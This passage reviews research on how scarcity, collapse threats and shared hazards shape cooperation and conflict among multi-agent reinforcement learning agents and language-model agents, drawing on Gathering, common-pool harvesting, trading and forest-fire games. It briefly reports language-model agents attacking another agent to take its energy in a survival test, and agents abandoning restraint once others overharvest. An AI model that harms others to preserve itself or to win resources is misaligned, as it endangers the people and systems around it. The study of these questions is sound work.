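The paper compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the payoffs are in the right order. Greed is a much stronger motive than fear, since defecting earns 0.6 more than cooperating against a cooperator but only 0.07 more against a defector. However, the matrix fails one of the conditions that Leibo and colleagues set, because two cooperators earn less in total (0.6) than a defector and a cooperator (0.89). Agents that took turns exploiting each other would average about 0.45 each, compared with 0.3 each if they always cooperated.

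In *Gossip Agents* (2026), agents in Harvest first stripped the apples, then learned to use the beam to keep some agents out of play so that the rest could harvest what grew back. Attacks can therefore raise the total harvest in some games, and treating every shot as a failure of cooperation would miss this.

Defectors in the Harvest matrix both stun others and strip the apples, so the matrix also can't show how much of the damage each behaviour causes.

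### Wolfpack

In the second game, Wolfpack, two agents called wolves chase a third agent, the prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward. Leibo and colleagues varied this distance and the size of the reward for a joint capture compared with a solo one. They measured cooperation by the average number of wolves present at a capture.

Wolves hunted together more when the joint reward was larger and when they could share it from farther apart. Sometimes they met first and hunted as a pair, and sometimes one wolf found the prey and waited for the other. The paper's introduction describes both games as Prisoner's Dilemmas, but its results for Wolfpack also include Chicken and the Stag Hunt.

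The researchers did not vary the amount of prey, so Wolfpack doesn't show how scarcity affects joint hunting, but it suggests how another kind of harshness might. The researchers justify the larger joint reward by supposing that scavengers may steal a carcass from a lone wolf, while two wolves can defend it. The game contains no scavengers and represents this risk only through the difference in rewards. If scavengers were more common, hunting alone would be less rewarding and agents would have more reason to hunt together. This would be an example of the common-enemy effect, and it would push behaviour in the opposite direction from scarcity in Gathering.

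### Patience, experience and skill

The agents' own properties also affected the results. Patient agents defected more readily in both games, but agents that learned from a larger store of recent experience (a million steps instead of 100,000) defected less. The researchers suggest that experience helps agents in Gathering more with dodging the beam than with aiming it, and gives wolves more chances to learn to coordinate.

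Neural network size was the only factor that had opposite effects in the two games. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, apparently because the harder skill to learn is aiming in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack.

A payoff matrix lists what each policy earns once an agent has learned it, but not how hard the policy is to learn. Two games with the same matrix may therefore lead to very different behaviour.

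Network size also affected how often agents fired, which complicates the claim about scarcity. According to DeepMind's summary, *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), agents with larger networks fired more regardless of how scarce the apples were. Agents with smaller networks therefore probably fired less partly because they lacked skill. A low firing rate may mean that an agent had nothing to gain from shooting or that it never learned to aim.

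### What the rate of fire leaves out

Firing is an imperfect measure of conflict because it includes misses as well as hits and doesn't distinguish an unprovoked attack from an attempt to stop an attacker. By the end of training, the agents still chose one action in ten at random, and one of their eight actions was to fire, so chance alone would produce a shot about once every 80 steps. These random shots can't explain the large differences between conditions, but they mean that a low rate of fire isn't evidence of even mild hostility.

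A more serious limitation is that agents in Gathering have no way to help each other. They can't share apples, warn of danger or guard each other's food. The most cooperative thing an agent can do is leave the other alone. The agents in the plentiful worlds did this, but they had no reason to do anything else, so they weren't cooperating in any strong sense.

Scarcity could therefore only worsen relations in Gathering or leave them unchanged. In ecological terms, the game measures one kind of competition but not facilitation, such as when a plant helps its neighbour by shading it. The result is good evidence that scarcity makes it worthwhile to exclude a rival, but very weak evidence about whether scarcity makes agents less willing to help.

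### Other games with attacks

Later experiments in which agents can gain by removing rivals are broadly consistent with the finding, but few vary scarcity alone. *MAgent* (2017), a platform for simulating very large groups, includes a game in which agents can eat food or kill each other to monopolise it. The agents learned to rush for the food but tried to kill each other when two came close.

*Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018) provides the closest test of the effect of scarcity. It placed either 230 or 630 agents in a world with 160 pieces of food. On average, 227 of the 230 survived, compared with 490 of the 630, so the death rate rose from about 1% to 22%. With 630 agents, those near the food rushed in to eat, while those further away started killing others.

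This fits the results from Gathering, and it is useful because the game and the learning method were different. But adding agents also makes them meet more often, so crowding could have caused some of the killing. A cleaner test would keep the number of agents constant and reduce the food. The paper is also inconsistent about whether killing another agent earned a reward or a penalty, which makes it hard to say why the agents did it.

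Other studies keep scarcity the same and change how agents learn. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) used a version of Gathering in which apples took 40 steps to reappear and an agent that was hit was removed for 20. Each agent estimated how cooperative the other was and then behaved slightly more cooperatively itself. Two such agents reached full cooperation even if both started out aggressive. Apples were no more plentiful by the end, so scarcity alone did not determine whether the agents fought.

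In *Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), 20 agents shared a field with 12 pieces of food, and attacking another agent earned more than eating. Agents that combined information from their neighbours attacked about half as often as those using one of the other methods tested. *In Trust We Survive* (2026) added a trust mechanism to agents harvesting a shared grid. Over 30 runs, these agents clashed less over the resource and more of it remained, although each agent was rewarded only for what it collected itself.

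Researchers still use Gathering as a test. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* used a version with about 120 places where apples grow and a regrowth time of 25 steps. It describes aggression in this version as a waste of time that reduces the total reward. Because the regrowth time never changed, the paper provides no new evidence about scarcity.

Evolution can produce attacks too, even in agents that receive no rewards. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, simulated evolving populations in which a single attack kills everything in a small area. Attackers can then feed on the resources their victims leave behind. Agents that could see their surroundings evolved to forage and attack better than agents that could not. The experiment shares Gathering's main limitation, which is that agents have no action for helping one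 another.

### Scarcity among traders

A shortage has different effects if agents can trade but not attack. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a world called Fruit Market with two kinds of agents. Apple Farmers harvest apples easily and bananas with difficulty, but get 8 points for eating a banana and 1 for an apple. For Banana Farmers, both are reversed. Five agents of each kind move around the map and can offer up to three of one fruit for up to three of the other. When two nearby agents make compatible offers, the program swaps the fruit, so neither can cheat.

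The agents learned to produce what they were good at and trade it for what they preferred. The researchers then varied the density of apple trees and banana trees separately, from a fifth of normal to five times normal. When apples were scarcer, agents gave more bananas for them. The game didn't require this, since the agents would have gained from trading at any of the available exchange rates.

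Shortage therefore mostly changed the terms of cooperation without ending it. The main exception came when banana trees were at a fifth of their normal density. Apple Farmers could then get so little for their apples that they sold almost none and ate them instead. This resembles the collapse of facilitation in plants under extreme stress, when a plant can no longer provide enough benefit to its neighbour. However, each setting involved only one population of agents, so the collapse might not happen every time.

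An agent that ate nothing for 30 steps began to lose a point per step. When the researchers removed this hunger penalty, trade hardly ever emerged, and the agents earned much less overall. But trained agents in the normal game almost never went hungry, so the penalty must have mattered while they were still learning.

Johanson and colleagues considered two explanations for why agents did not learn to trade without hunger. The agents might eat every fruit at once and have nothing left to offer, or they might grow only the fruit they liked to eat, which nobody would want to trade for. To test these, they removed the hunger penalty and made it impossible for farmers to grow the fruit they liked to eat. Trade then emerged, but more slowly than with hunger, and at first the agents still ate almost everything immediately. Both explanations therefore seem partly right. Hunger gave the agents a reason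 to carry spare fruit, which let them discover trade by accident.

Another kind of hardship, a larger penalty for movement, had the opposite effect. Raising the penalty from 0.25 to 1 point per square largely ended trade between agents. But when the researchers added a market with a fixed location and offer, agents traded reliably even with the larger penalty. Trade was still worthwhile, but the larger penalty seems to have made it too hard for agents to learn together where to meet and what to offer.

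These results also depended on the program enforcing the swaps. When agents could only drop fruit on the ground or give it to a neighbour, they soon stopped doing either. An agent that gives something away loses it at once and gains only if the other agent happens to give something back.

### Trading around a campfire

In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) got agents to trade without enforcement by making the nights dangerous. In their Trading Game, four agents collect fruits on one side of a grid and greens on the other. Eating one kind of food earns 0.1 points per step, and eating both together earns 1. Days and nights last 24 steps each. During the day an agent can empty one patch of food, but to collect both kinds alone it must stay out after dark. Agents lose points in the dark unless they stand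 near a campfire in the middle of the grid.

For most of the early training, the agents came back to the fire each night and did nothing there. After about 55,000 rounds, they began to exchange food. One agent dropped half a unit and stayed close enough to take it back. If its partner also dropped food, the two changed places and picked up each other's food. Garbus and Pollack tried to cheat the trained agents by taking control of one partner, but the other always took its food back in time.

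They then compared three levels of danger, with five runs at each:

| Largest loss per step at night | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| 10 points | Stayed by the fire and exchanged food in both directions |
| 3 points | Stayed out late to collect both foods, and exchanged least |
| 0 points | Gave away some surplus food but rarely got anything back |

Agents in the most dangerous setting earned the most. Those facing the middle penalty lost more points to the dark than those facing the largest one, because they stayed out longer. The food supply was the same in every setting, so the danger caused these differences. Under a large penalty, agents lost too many points if they tried to be self-sufficient, and the same agents stayed close together for long periods, which gave them time to discover exchange. Without the penalty, agents met less often, and ten days of computing may have been too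 little for them to learn to trade.

When Garbus and Pollack made one food more common than the other, agents at first gave away large amounts of the common food without receiving anything. They had more than they could eat, so they lost nothing by giving it away. Agents with the scarcer food then began to offer some in return, which encouraged further gifts. Eventually agents were trading the two foods in nearly equal amounts.

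Agents also found ways to harm each other even though the game had no attack action. In one run, two agents shared a single patch of fruit, and one of them was left without a trading partner. It began to stand in the way when the other two tried to trade. The agent with greens learned to drop some food a short distance away and trade while the excluded agent went to collect it. When the researchers controlled the agent with greens and dropped no food, the excluded agent blocked the trade. Leaving out an attack action makes some forms of conflict impossible, but agents may still use ordinary movement as a threat.

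### When sharing is an investment

In Gathering, patience makes agents more aggressive because the benefit of an attack comes later. Where agents can share food, patience may have the opposite effect. Mazzolini and Celani studied this in *Generosity, selfishness and exploitation as optimal greedy strategies for resource sharing* (2019), using a mathematical model based on vampire bats, which sometimes share blood with bats that failed to feed.

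In each round, one of two players finds food and either splits it equally or keeps a larger part. A player that gets less than a minimum amount becomes too weak to find anything if its turn comes next. A player that shares therefore has less food now, but its partner stays strong enough to find food and may share it later. Mazzolini and Celani found that equal sharing can be the best strategy even though both players care only about their own food. This was more likely when players looked further ahead, when they were similarly good at finding food, and when food was more available.

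Whether sharing works depends on supply. Suppose each player needs 0.5 units to stay healthy, and a selfish player keeps 75% of what it finds. If it finds 1 unit, an equal split keeps both players healthy, while a selfish split leaves the partner only 0.25. If it finds 0.8 units, an equal split gives each player 0.4, and both become too weak to forage, whereas keeping 75% gives the finder 0.6, enough to stay healthy. Sharing equally is then the worse choice, however patient the players are.

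If the finder has 2 units, it can keep 75% and still leave its partner the 0.5 it needs. An equal split would give the finder less food without improving its partner's health. In this example, sharing is therefore best at moderate supplies, not at very high or very low ones. Mazzolini and Celani calculated the best strategies but did not train any agents, so the model does not show whether agents would learn them.

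The option to give can also help agents cooperate when relying on each other is risky. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) let selfish agents give part of their reward to others in risky coordination games. Agents with this option more often reached the outcome that was better for everyone. The study did not test the effect of scarcity.

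### Agents built on language models

More recent experiments have varied scarcity among agents built on language models, with less uniform results. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied agents that repeatedly chose whether to use a shared resource of limited capacity, without knowing the limit. Some also learned by reinforcement. Learning and a greater variety of models led to more overloads when capacity was scarce, but reduced them almost to zero when it was plentiful. Overloads occurred when too many agents tried to use the resource at once, so scarcity can lead to bad collective outcomes without any attacks.

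In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), scarcity shortened how long agents shared a battery fairly. *The Energy Society* (2026) halved the number of available jobs and found that some agents struggled while others were barely affected.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let agents share energy or kill another agent to take it, a choice that Gathering does not offer. In one test, two agents stood side by side with little energy left and no source to replenish it. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and never shared, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared in 83.3% and never attacked. The agents did not learn during the test, so the difference comes from their earlier training.

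## Scarcity that the agents cause themselves

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided how scarce food would be. An apple in Gathering grew back after a fixed number of steps, however many the agents had already picked. With fisheries, pastures and groundwater, people who take too much this year leave less for next year, so their behaviour creates harsh conditions as well as responding to them. Economists call such a stock a common-pool resource, meaning that anyone can draw on it and whatever one user takes is no longer there for the others.

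### How a patch recovers or dies

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) gave learning agents a resource of this kind in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. The chance that an apple reappears in an empty place depends on how many apples remain within two squares. The chance at each step is 1% if one or two remain, 5% if three or four remain, and 10% if more than four remain. If none remain, nothing grows there until the game resets.

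Suppose a patch has ten places for apples and, to keep the example simple, every apple counts as a neighbour of every empty place. The patch then regrows at these rates:

| Apples left | Empty places | Chance for each empty place | New apples per step, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
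| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Two agents that each pick an apple every ten steps take 0.2 apples per step between them. If they arrive when five apples are left, the patch regrows faster than they pick and recovers to about eight apples. If they arrive when two are left and pick at the same rate, the patch regrows at less than half that rate, and they will probably eat the last apple and kill the patch. If they left this patch alone, it would grow back to five apples in about 19 steps on average.

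Six such agents take 0.6 apples per step, which is more than the patch can regrow at any size, so they will probably destroy it whatever its starting size. *Managing ecological thresholds of a risky commons* found a similar problem in a mathematical model of a shared stock. Even when punishment and inspection made everyone cooperate, the stock still ran out if it regrew more slowly than the cooperators harvested it.

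An agent that leaves an apple on the tree gives up the whole apple but shares the regrowth with the other agents. If twelve agents divide the harvest equally, the apple must lead to twelve more before the agent that left it breaks even. A lone agent gets the full benefit, and when Perolat and colleagues trained a single agent on a small map, it learned to harvest efficiently without exhausting the apples.

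### Twelve harvesters

The main experiment put twelve independent Q-learners on a larger, open map that several agents could easily strip but one agent could not. Each game lasted 1,000 steps. As in Gathering, agents could fire a beam that carried no direct reward or penalty, but here a single hit removed an agent for 25 steps.

An agent's own score reveals little about how the group is doing, so the researchers measured the group in four ways. In the formulas, N is the number of agents, T the number of steps, and Rᵢ agent i's total reward.

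- Efficiency is the group's reward per step, or ΣRᵢ / T.
- Equality is 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2NΣRᵢ). It is 1 if all agents earn the same, and with twelve agents it falls to about 0.08 if one of them gets everything.
- Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their rewards. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps gives about 500, while a steady harvest that ends at step 500 because the apples are gone gives about 250.
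- Peace is the average number of agents in play. It is 12 if nobody fires successfully. If every agent is removed four times, the group loses 12 × 4 × 25 = 1,200 agent-steps, and peace is 10.8.

### From plenty to collapse to conflict

The group went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 games, apples stayed plentiful. The agents began by wandering at random and eating whatever apples they came across, which left enough for the stock to regrow. They gained nothing by firing and soon learned not to, so peace increased. Efficiency was close to the highest it would reach.

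Then the agents became too good at finding apples. Each harvested as fast as it could, the patches had no time to recover, and the apples ran out about halfway through a game. At the low point, the agents collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random. Perolat and colleagues call this phase "tragedy", after the tragedy of the commons.

The recovery began after about 1,500 games, when agents learned to remove their rivals if apples were very scarce, much as they had in Gathering. They gradually learned to fire when apples were more plentiful too. Peace kept falling, but efficiency and sustainability rose until they slightly exceeded their original levels.

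Conflict helped because an agent that is out of play can't eat. In the example above, removing two of the six agents lowers the harvest from 0.6 to 0.4 apples per step, which a patch with five or more apples can sustain. The agents didn't need to value the stock for this to work. Each fired for its own benefit, and that happened to reduce the harvest to a sustainable level.

Agents trained without the ability to fire often used up the apples before the end of a game, and their final sustainability was considerably lower. This is good evidence that the removals caused the recovery, rather than the agents learning restraint with more practice.

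This complicates the lesson of Gathering. Scarcity started the fighting, but the fighting then helped make apples plentiful, and the agents were still fighting at the end. Someone who compared only the second and third phases would find more conflict when apples were more abundant and might conclude that abundance causes aggression. When agents affect their own food supply, a correlation between scarcity and conflict doesn't show which caused the other.

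### Territories and inequality

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It learned to keep the others out of one part of the map and to harvest there without exhausting the apples. It moved over a smaller area than the others and earned more, while they stripped most of the rest of the map.

An agent that guarded a territory had more reason to leave apples unpicked, because it would probably get them later. On an open map, another agent would probably take them first. Perolat and colleagues note that lobster fishers and participants in laboratory games have also divided shared resources into territories.

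Exclusion was less benign when all the agents could fire and the map had walls. The researchers compared maps with the same arrangement of apples but different access to four regions. Regions with a single entrance were the easiest to guard, and maps with such regions produced the most unequal rewards. The first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the harvest for a long time. The others eventually caught up where the regions were equally productive, but never did on a further map where one region had denser, faster-growing apples. Learning first gave no lasting advantage on maps with extra entrances or no walls.

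### Peace and cooperation

In the last phase, peace fell while sustainability rose, so whether the agents became more cooperative depends on whether cooperation means leaving others alone or keeping the shared stock alive. No agent was trying to keep the stock alive. Peace and sustainability were both high in the early phase, but only because the agents were still too unskilled to do much damage.

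More fighting wasn't always better for the group either. The researchers estimated how much agents earned in every mixture of firing and non-firing agents. Late in training, an agent earned more by firing however many others fired, so self-interest led towards all twelve firing. But average earnings were highest when only five fired.

Cooperation is hard to judge even over a whole policy. An agent that fires harms its target for 25 steps but may help everyone who is still harvesting. *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence* (Barfuss, 2024) finds a similar problem in much simpler games, where agents that take turns exploiting each other can earn more reward than agents that cooperate steadily. It concludes that the meaning of cooperation depends on context. A study of a shared resource should therefore report the state of the stock, the total harvest and how the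 agents divide it, as well as how often they attack.

### The threat of collapse

Conflict can save a common resource, but it harms the agents involved. Agents might instead use less of the resource because they expect its collapse to hurt them. Wolfram Barfuss and his co-authors studied this possibility in *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), using a game with two environmental states, one prosperous and one degraded.

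*Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with two players. In the prosperous state, the players face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −2. Each defector adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the environment collapses at that step. After a collapse, both players get −5 per step whatever they do, and the environment has a 1% chance of recovering at each step.

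Suppose both players have been cooperating. A player that defects once will usually get 3 instead of 1, but one time in ten it will trigger a collapse and get −5. The average is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.2, so the immediate gain from defecting is 1.2. Against this, the player has to weigh a 10% chance of a long period in the degraded state. With discount factor γ, the expected future loss is

0.1 × 6γ / (1 − 0.99γ)

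where 6 is the difference between getting 1 and getting −5. If γ is 0.5, the loss is about 0.6 and defecting is worthwhile. If γ is 0.8, it is about 2.3 and defecting is a mistake. The two sides balance at about 0.67.

Simulated learners behaved much as this suggests. From 250 random starting points, they always ended up defecting when the discount factor was below 0.7 and always ended up cooperating when it was above 0.85. In between, the outcome depended on how cooperative they were at the start. The threat of collapse was enough to produce cooperation even though the players had no memory of each other's past actions and so could not reward or punish each other.

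Two groups facing the same danger, with the same concern for the future, could also behave in opposite ways because one had been more patient in the past. When Barfuss and colleagues slowly raised the discount factor during learning, the players kept defecting until it reached about 0.83. When the researchers lowered it again, cooperation lasted until about 0.7. Learning was slow in this range, taking roughly ten times as long at a discount factor of about 0.75 as at high values.

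A worse collapse makes cooperation easier to sustain. If each player loses 10 per step in the degraded state instead of 5, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.39 instead of 0.67. This is a form of the common-enemy effect in which the shared threat is a possible future collapse. Once the environment has collapsed, neither player can speed up its recovery, so the harshness they experience then gives them no reason to cooperate.

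Larger groups need a more severe threat before they cooperate. As a group grows, each defector's share of the responsibility for a collapse shrinks, so cooperating does less to prevent one but requires the same sacrifice. *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* finds that in large groups the severity needed per actor settles at a fixed value, which doesn't depend on how productive contributions are. In some conditions, even strong concern for the future isn't enough to produce cooperation. *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), a summary from the Stockholm Resilience Centre, a co-author's institute, describes the severity of the threat as the deciding factor.

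### When a worse outcome helps cooperation

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (September 2026) is a mathematical analysis of a game in which two players can each pay a cost c to give the other a benefit. The benefit is b_A in a productive state and a smaller b_B in a degraded one. The next state is productive if both players cooperate and degraded if either defects.

Cooperating in both states is stable for Q-learners if

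γ > c / (b_A − b_B)

A player that defects once saves c now, but the environment is degraded at the next step, so the player receives b_B instead of b_A. If both players then cooperate, the environment recovers and nothing else changes. Defecting is therefore a mistake if the delayed loss, γ(b_A − b_B), is greater than c.

The condition depends on the difference between the two states, so different kinds of harshness can have opposite effects:

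| Change, with c = 1 | b_A | b_B | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 2 | Above 0.33 |
| Degraded state gets worse | 5 | 1.5 | Above 0.29 |
| Degraded state gets milder | 5 | 3.5 | Above 0.67 |
| Both states get 40% worse | 3 | 1.2 | Above 0.56 |

Harsher consequences for defection make cooperation easier to sustain, but making the world poorer in every state makes it harder. If the degraded state is mild enough, even very patient agents can't sustain cooperation. With benefits of 5 and 4, for example, cooperation would require a discount factor above 1.

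The paper also gives a limit on group size. In a public goods game, the group multiplies each contribution by a factor r and divides the result equally. Each defector makes degradation more likely, and recovery requires everyone to contribute. If γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1, cooperation in both states is stable when the group size k satisfies

k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

The simulations used factors of 2.8 and 1.2 and a discount factor of 0.999, which puts the limit at about 4.4. Agents in groups of three learned to cooperate, and cooperation became less common as groups grew.

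These conditions show when cooperation can last, but they don't show that agents will find it. Mutual defection is stable in the two-player game as well. The simulated agents started out defecting and escaped partly through luck, because each update used a sample of only 64 interactions. Escapes become rarer with larger samples.

Perolat and colleagues' agents had a discount factor of 0.99, which is high for these models, but without the beam they still took all the apples on the map. One reason is that a step in the apple game is a single move on a grid, while a step in the two-state games is a complete decision about how to treat the environment. An apple 500 steps away is worth only 0.7% of an apple now. With twelve agents, each one's restraint also had less effect, and the agents had to learn how to hold back, whereas the simpler models provide restraint as a single action.

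A known end date can also make agents care less about the future. *Human Adaptive Behavior in Common Pool Resource Systems* modelled laboratory experiments in which people shared a renewable resource. When simulated users ignored the future, the resource collapsed early and the total harvest was poor. Giving the future more weight slowed or even reversed the overuse. But as the end of the experiment approached, users had fewer future harvests to protect, and cooperation broke down.

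### Recovering from shocks

Stocks can also fall for reasons unrelated to the harvesters, such as a storm or disease. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) tested whether agents could keep a shared stock alive through such shocks. Two agents harvested a tree with 16 apples on an 8 × 8 grid. In each 5,000-step test, the researchers removed apples at step 1,250, temporarily slowed regrowth from step 2,500, and made one agent move at random from step 3,750 to 3,900.

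The researchers used example games to infer a reward meant to encourage agents to protect the stock of apples. They recorded 500 games between agents moving at random, with a sudden loss of apples halfway through, and ranked the games by "cooperative resilience". This score compares a disturbed game with an undisturbed one on consumption, remaining apples, equality and how long agents go without food. It combines the results with a harmonic mean, so a very poor result on one measure lowers the whole score. A program then found a reward function that favoured the higher-ranked games.

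The most successful agents received both this shared reward and a reward for the apples they ate. They ate the last apple in only 13.2% of 500 tests, and they ate more overall than agents trained by the other methods. Some agents trained on the shared reward alone also scored well on resilience, but they did so by eating very little.

The researchers then tried four agents on a larger map with three trees, and removed apples at step 300 of 2,000:

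| Agents | Games in which they ate the last apple | Average apples eaten | Average length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own and shared reward | 6 of 50 | 22.9 | 1,923 steps |
| Own reward only | 25 of 50 | 16.7 | 1,450 steps |
| Random movement | 50 of 50 | 14.5 | 760 steps |

The first two groups differed by a statistically significant amount in harvest and game length, but not in resilience score. Random agents did worst here, although they had preserved the apples in Perolat and colleagues' game. Careless harvesting is sustainable only when the stock is large enough for the number of harvesters.

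These results are stronger evidence about incentives than about harshness. The successful reward used features the researchers chose by hand, including the number of apples left, so the agents had a direct reason to protect the stock. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues also included all three shocks in every main test, so we can't tell which was hardest to survive, or whether any of them made the agents more cooperative than they would have been in a stable world.

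### Harvesting under unfamiliar rules

Agents that know how fast a resource regrows can work out how much to leave. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) withholds this information in an orchard game with six patches and up to five colours of apple. Each apple passes through three stages of ripeness, and hidden rules determine how much an apple of each colour and stage is worth and how fast it regrows after an agent picks it. There are 60,466,176 possible sets of rules. The most valuable stage to eat may be the slowest to regrow, and regrowth also depends on how many apples remain nearby.

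Guo and colleagues tested eight language models on three sets of rules each. The models received no training in the game but could keep notes. Five copies of the same model played five rounds of up to 400 steps under one set of rules, then faced a new set. The copies could not communicate.

Every team exhausted the orchard in every round. Most models earned about as much as a simple program that ate apples as fast as possible, even though they kept discovering more of the hidden rules. Only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol clearly did better. Claude's teams kept the orchard alive longest because they worked out that they should wait for apples to regrow, but they held back most in the second round. From the third round on, nearly all of Claude's agents noted that holding back didn't help, since the others would strip the patches anyway.

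In another test, one copy of Claude played with four other models. The orchard ran out of apples as quickly as it did for the weaker teams, and Claude earned no more than those teams had. "Apples held back mostly go to others," it wrote in its notes. It still picked apples at their most valuable stage but stopped leaving them to regrow.

Scarcity that agents cause themselves can lead to further overuse. In the orchard, the more careful agents learned to stop being careful when others overused it, which made the overuse worse. Every model failed to preserve the orchard, though the ranking of the models is uncertain because there were only three sets of rules per model. In Perolat and colleagues' game, by contrast, scarcity led to conflict, which reduced the harvest and let the stock recover.

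The outcome was different in a second game from the same study, where apples grew only if someone cleaned a polluted river. In a mixed team, the single copy of Claude kept cleaning while two of the other models almost stopped. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, though Claude earned far less than it did among its own copies. One agent can keep a river clean without help, but it can't preserve an orchard if the others eat the apples it leaves.

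## Predators, fire and other shared hazards

Food eaten by one animal is gone for the others, but protection from many hazards can be shared. If a meerkat spots a hawk and raises the alarm, its companions become safer too, and one animal's safety doesn't reduce another's. Plant ecologists noticed a similar difference when they separated cold and salt from shortages of water.

An agent may gain when a rival disappears during a food shortage, because more food is left, but when the group is in danger it may lose a lookout. Keeping watch takes effort, though, so each agent has a reason to leave it to the others. Some protection also can't be shared, as when an animal hides behind another.

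### Keeping watch

*Many-Eyes and Sentinels in Selfish and Cooperative Groups* (Pilgrim, Bate and colleagues, 2025) models this problem by giving each animal a net benefit of b(S) − c(v), where v is the animal's own vigilance, S is the group's total vigilance, b(S) is the protection everyone shares, and c(v) is the loss the animal alone bears.

Suppose four animals look out for a predator, and the chance that at least one of them spots it is 1 − e^(−S), where S is their total vigilance. Each animal would expect to lose r if none of them watched, and a vigilance of v lowers its own payoff by v². A selfish animal increases its vigilance until the burden of watching more would outweigh the extra protection it gets. A cooperative group also counts the protection that each animal gives the other three.

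| Threat (r) | Vigilance of each selfish animal | Chance that they spot the predator | Vigilance of each cooperative animal | Chance that they spot the predator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 70% | 0.51 | 87% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 89% | 0.80 | 96% |

The selfish animals watch more when the threat is greater, which protects their companions, but they care no more about those companions than before. At both levels of threat, they watch less than would be best for the group. So if agents do more protective work under danger, it may only be because they have more at stake themselves.

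Who keeps watch also depends on how the burden of watching builds up over time. In an open field, each extra minute is harder on the animal than the last because it gets hungrier, and selfish animals end up sharing the work equally. Where there is a tree or mound, reaching the lookout is a burden but staying there adds little, so one or a few sentinels do all the watching. Pilgrim and colleagues find that sentinels can be stable when animals keep adjusting to each other, but not when vigilance is a fixed inherited trait, because mutants that watch less can freeload. Learning agents might therefore keep up an arrangement that natural selection would eliminate, although the study trained no agents to test this.

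### Thirty agents in a burning forest

Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues trained 30 independent learners to deal with a shared hazard on a 10 × 10 grid whose opposite edges join. Each agent had its own neural network and saw only the 7 × 7 square around it. It could step forward, turn left or right, or cut down the tree in front of it. Agents collected fruit by stepping onto a fruit-bearing tree.

Agents could cut down a tree only when it had no fruit, and they earned no reward for doing so. Cutting removed a source of future fruit but left a gap that fire couldn't cross. In the main run, each empty cell had an 8% chance of growing a new tree at every step. Training lasted 16,000 episodes of 500 steps.

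The agents' first successful strategy, used between about episodes 1,000 and 2,000, was to huddle together at the start of each episode and stay there. They spent about 60% of their actions cutting down the trees around them. They rarely burned but collected almost no fruit. This was still much better than wandering at random, because the penalty for burning was much larger than the reward for a piece of fruit.

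Over the next few thousand episodes the group spread out, leaving spaces between agents that were too small for fire to travel through. After about episode 7,000, the agents began to cut more selectively, removing the trees directly in front of, behind and beside them and tending to leave those on the diagonals. Fire in this model never spreads diagonally, so the best arrangement is a chessboard, with trees on the black squares and bare ground on the white ones. A spark can burn all 100 trees in a full forest, but only one of the 50 trees on a perfect chessboard.

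The agents cut as often as before, but there were now more trees and fewer fires. Their average reward levelled off near its maximum at about episode 10,000.

### Too little fire and too much

Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues then varied the chance of regrowth from 0.1% to 10% per step and the chance that a tree catches fire by itself from 0 to 40%. They scored each forest on how closely it resembled a chessboard. A perfect chessboard scores 1, and a full or empty forest scores 0.5.

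The highest score was 0.92, at an intermediate setting. A caption gives this setting as 4% regrowth and a 0.4% chance of fire, but the main text gives 6% and 0.6%. The pattern did not hold when regrowth reached 10%, or when there was no fire, too much fire or too few trees.

Most of these failures are easy to explain. Without fire, cutting down trees only destroys future fruit. If trees are already sparse, fire can't spread far even without cutting. If each tree has a 40% chance of igniting at every step, it lasts two or three steps on average, however well the agents separate it from its neighbours. Fast regrowth makes the pattern hard to maintain, because to keep 50 cells bare the agents must remove about five new trees per step at 10% regrowth, compared with two at 4%.

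This looks like the hump-shaped curve that some ecologists have found in plants. But the chessboard score measures where the trees stand, and a low score means different things at the two ends of the range. Agents in a forest without fire don't need firebreaks, so it would be odd to call their low score a collapse in cooperation. If the forest burns constantly, agents may badly need protection but be unable to provide it. The researchers also ran only one simulation per setting and recorded its highest score, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

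### Firebreaks and freeloaders

The paper describes the chessboard as cooperation. This is correct if cooperation means behaviour that benefits others, because a gap in the trees protects the agents on both sides from fire. But an agent that clears the ground around itself is also the first to benefit. The agents may have protected one another without giving anything up to do so, as a nurse shrub does when it shades a seedling.

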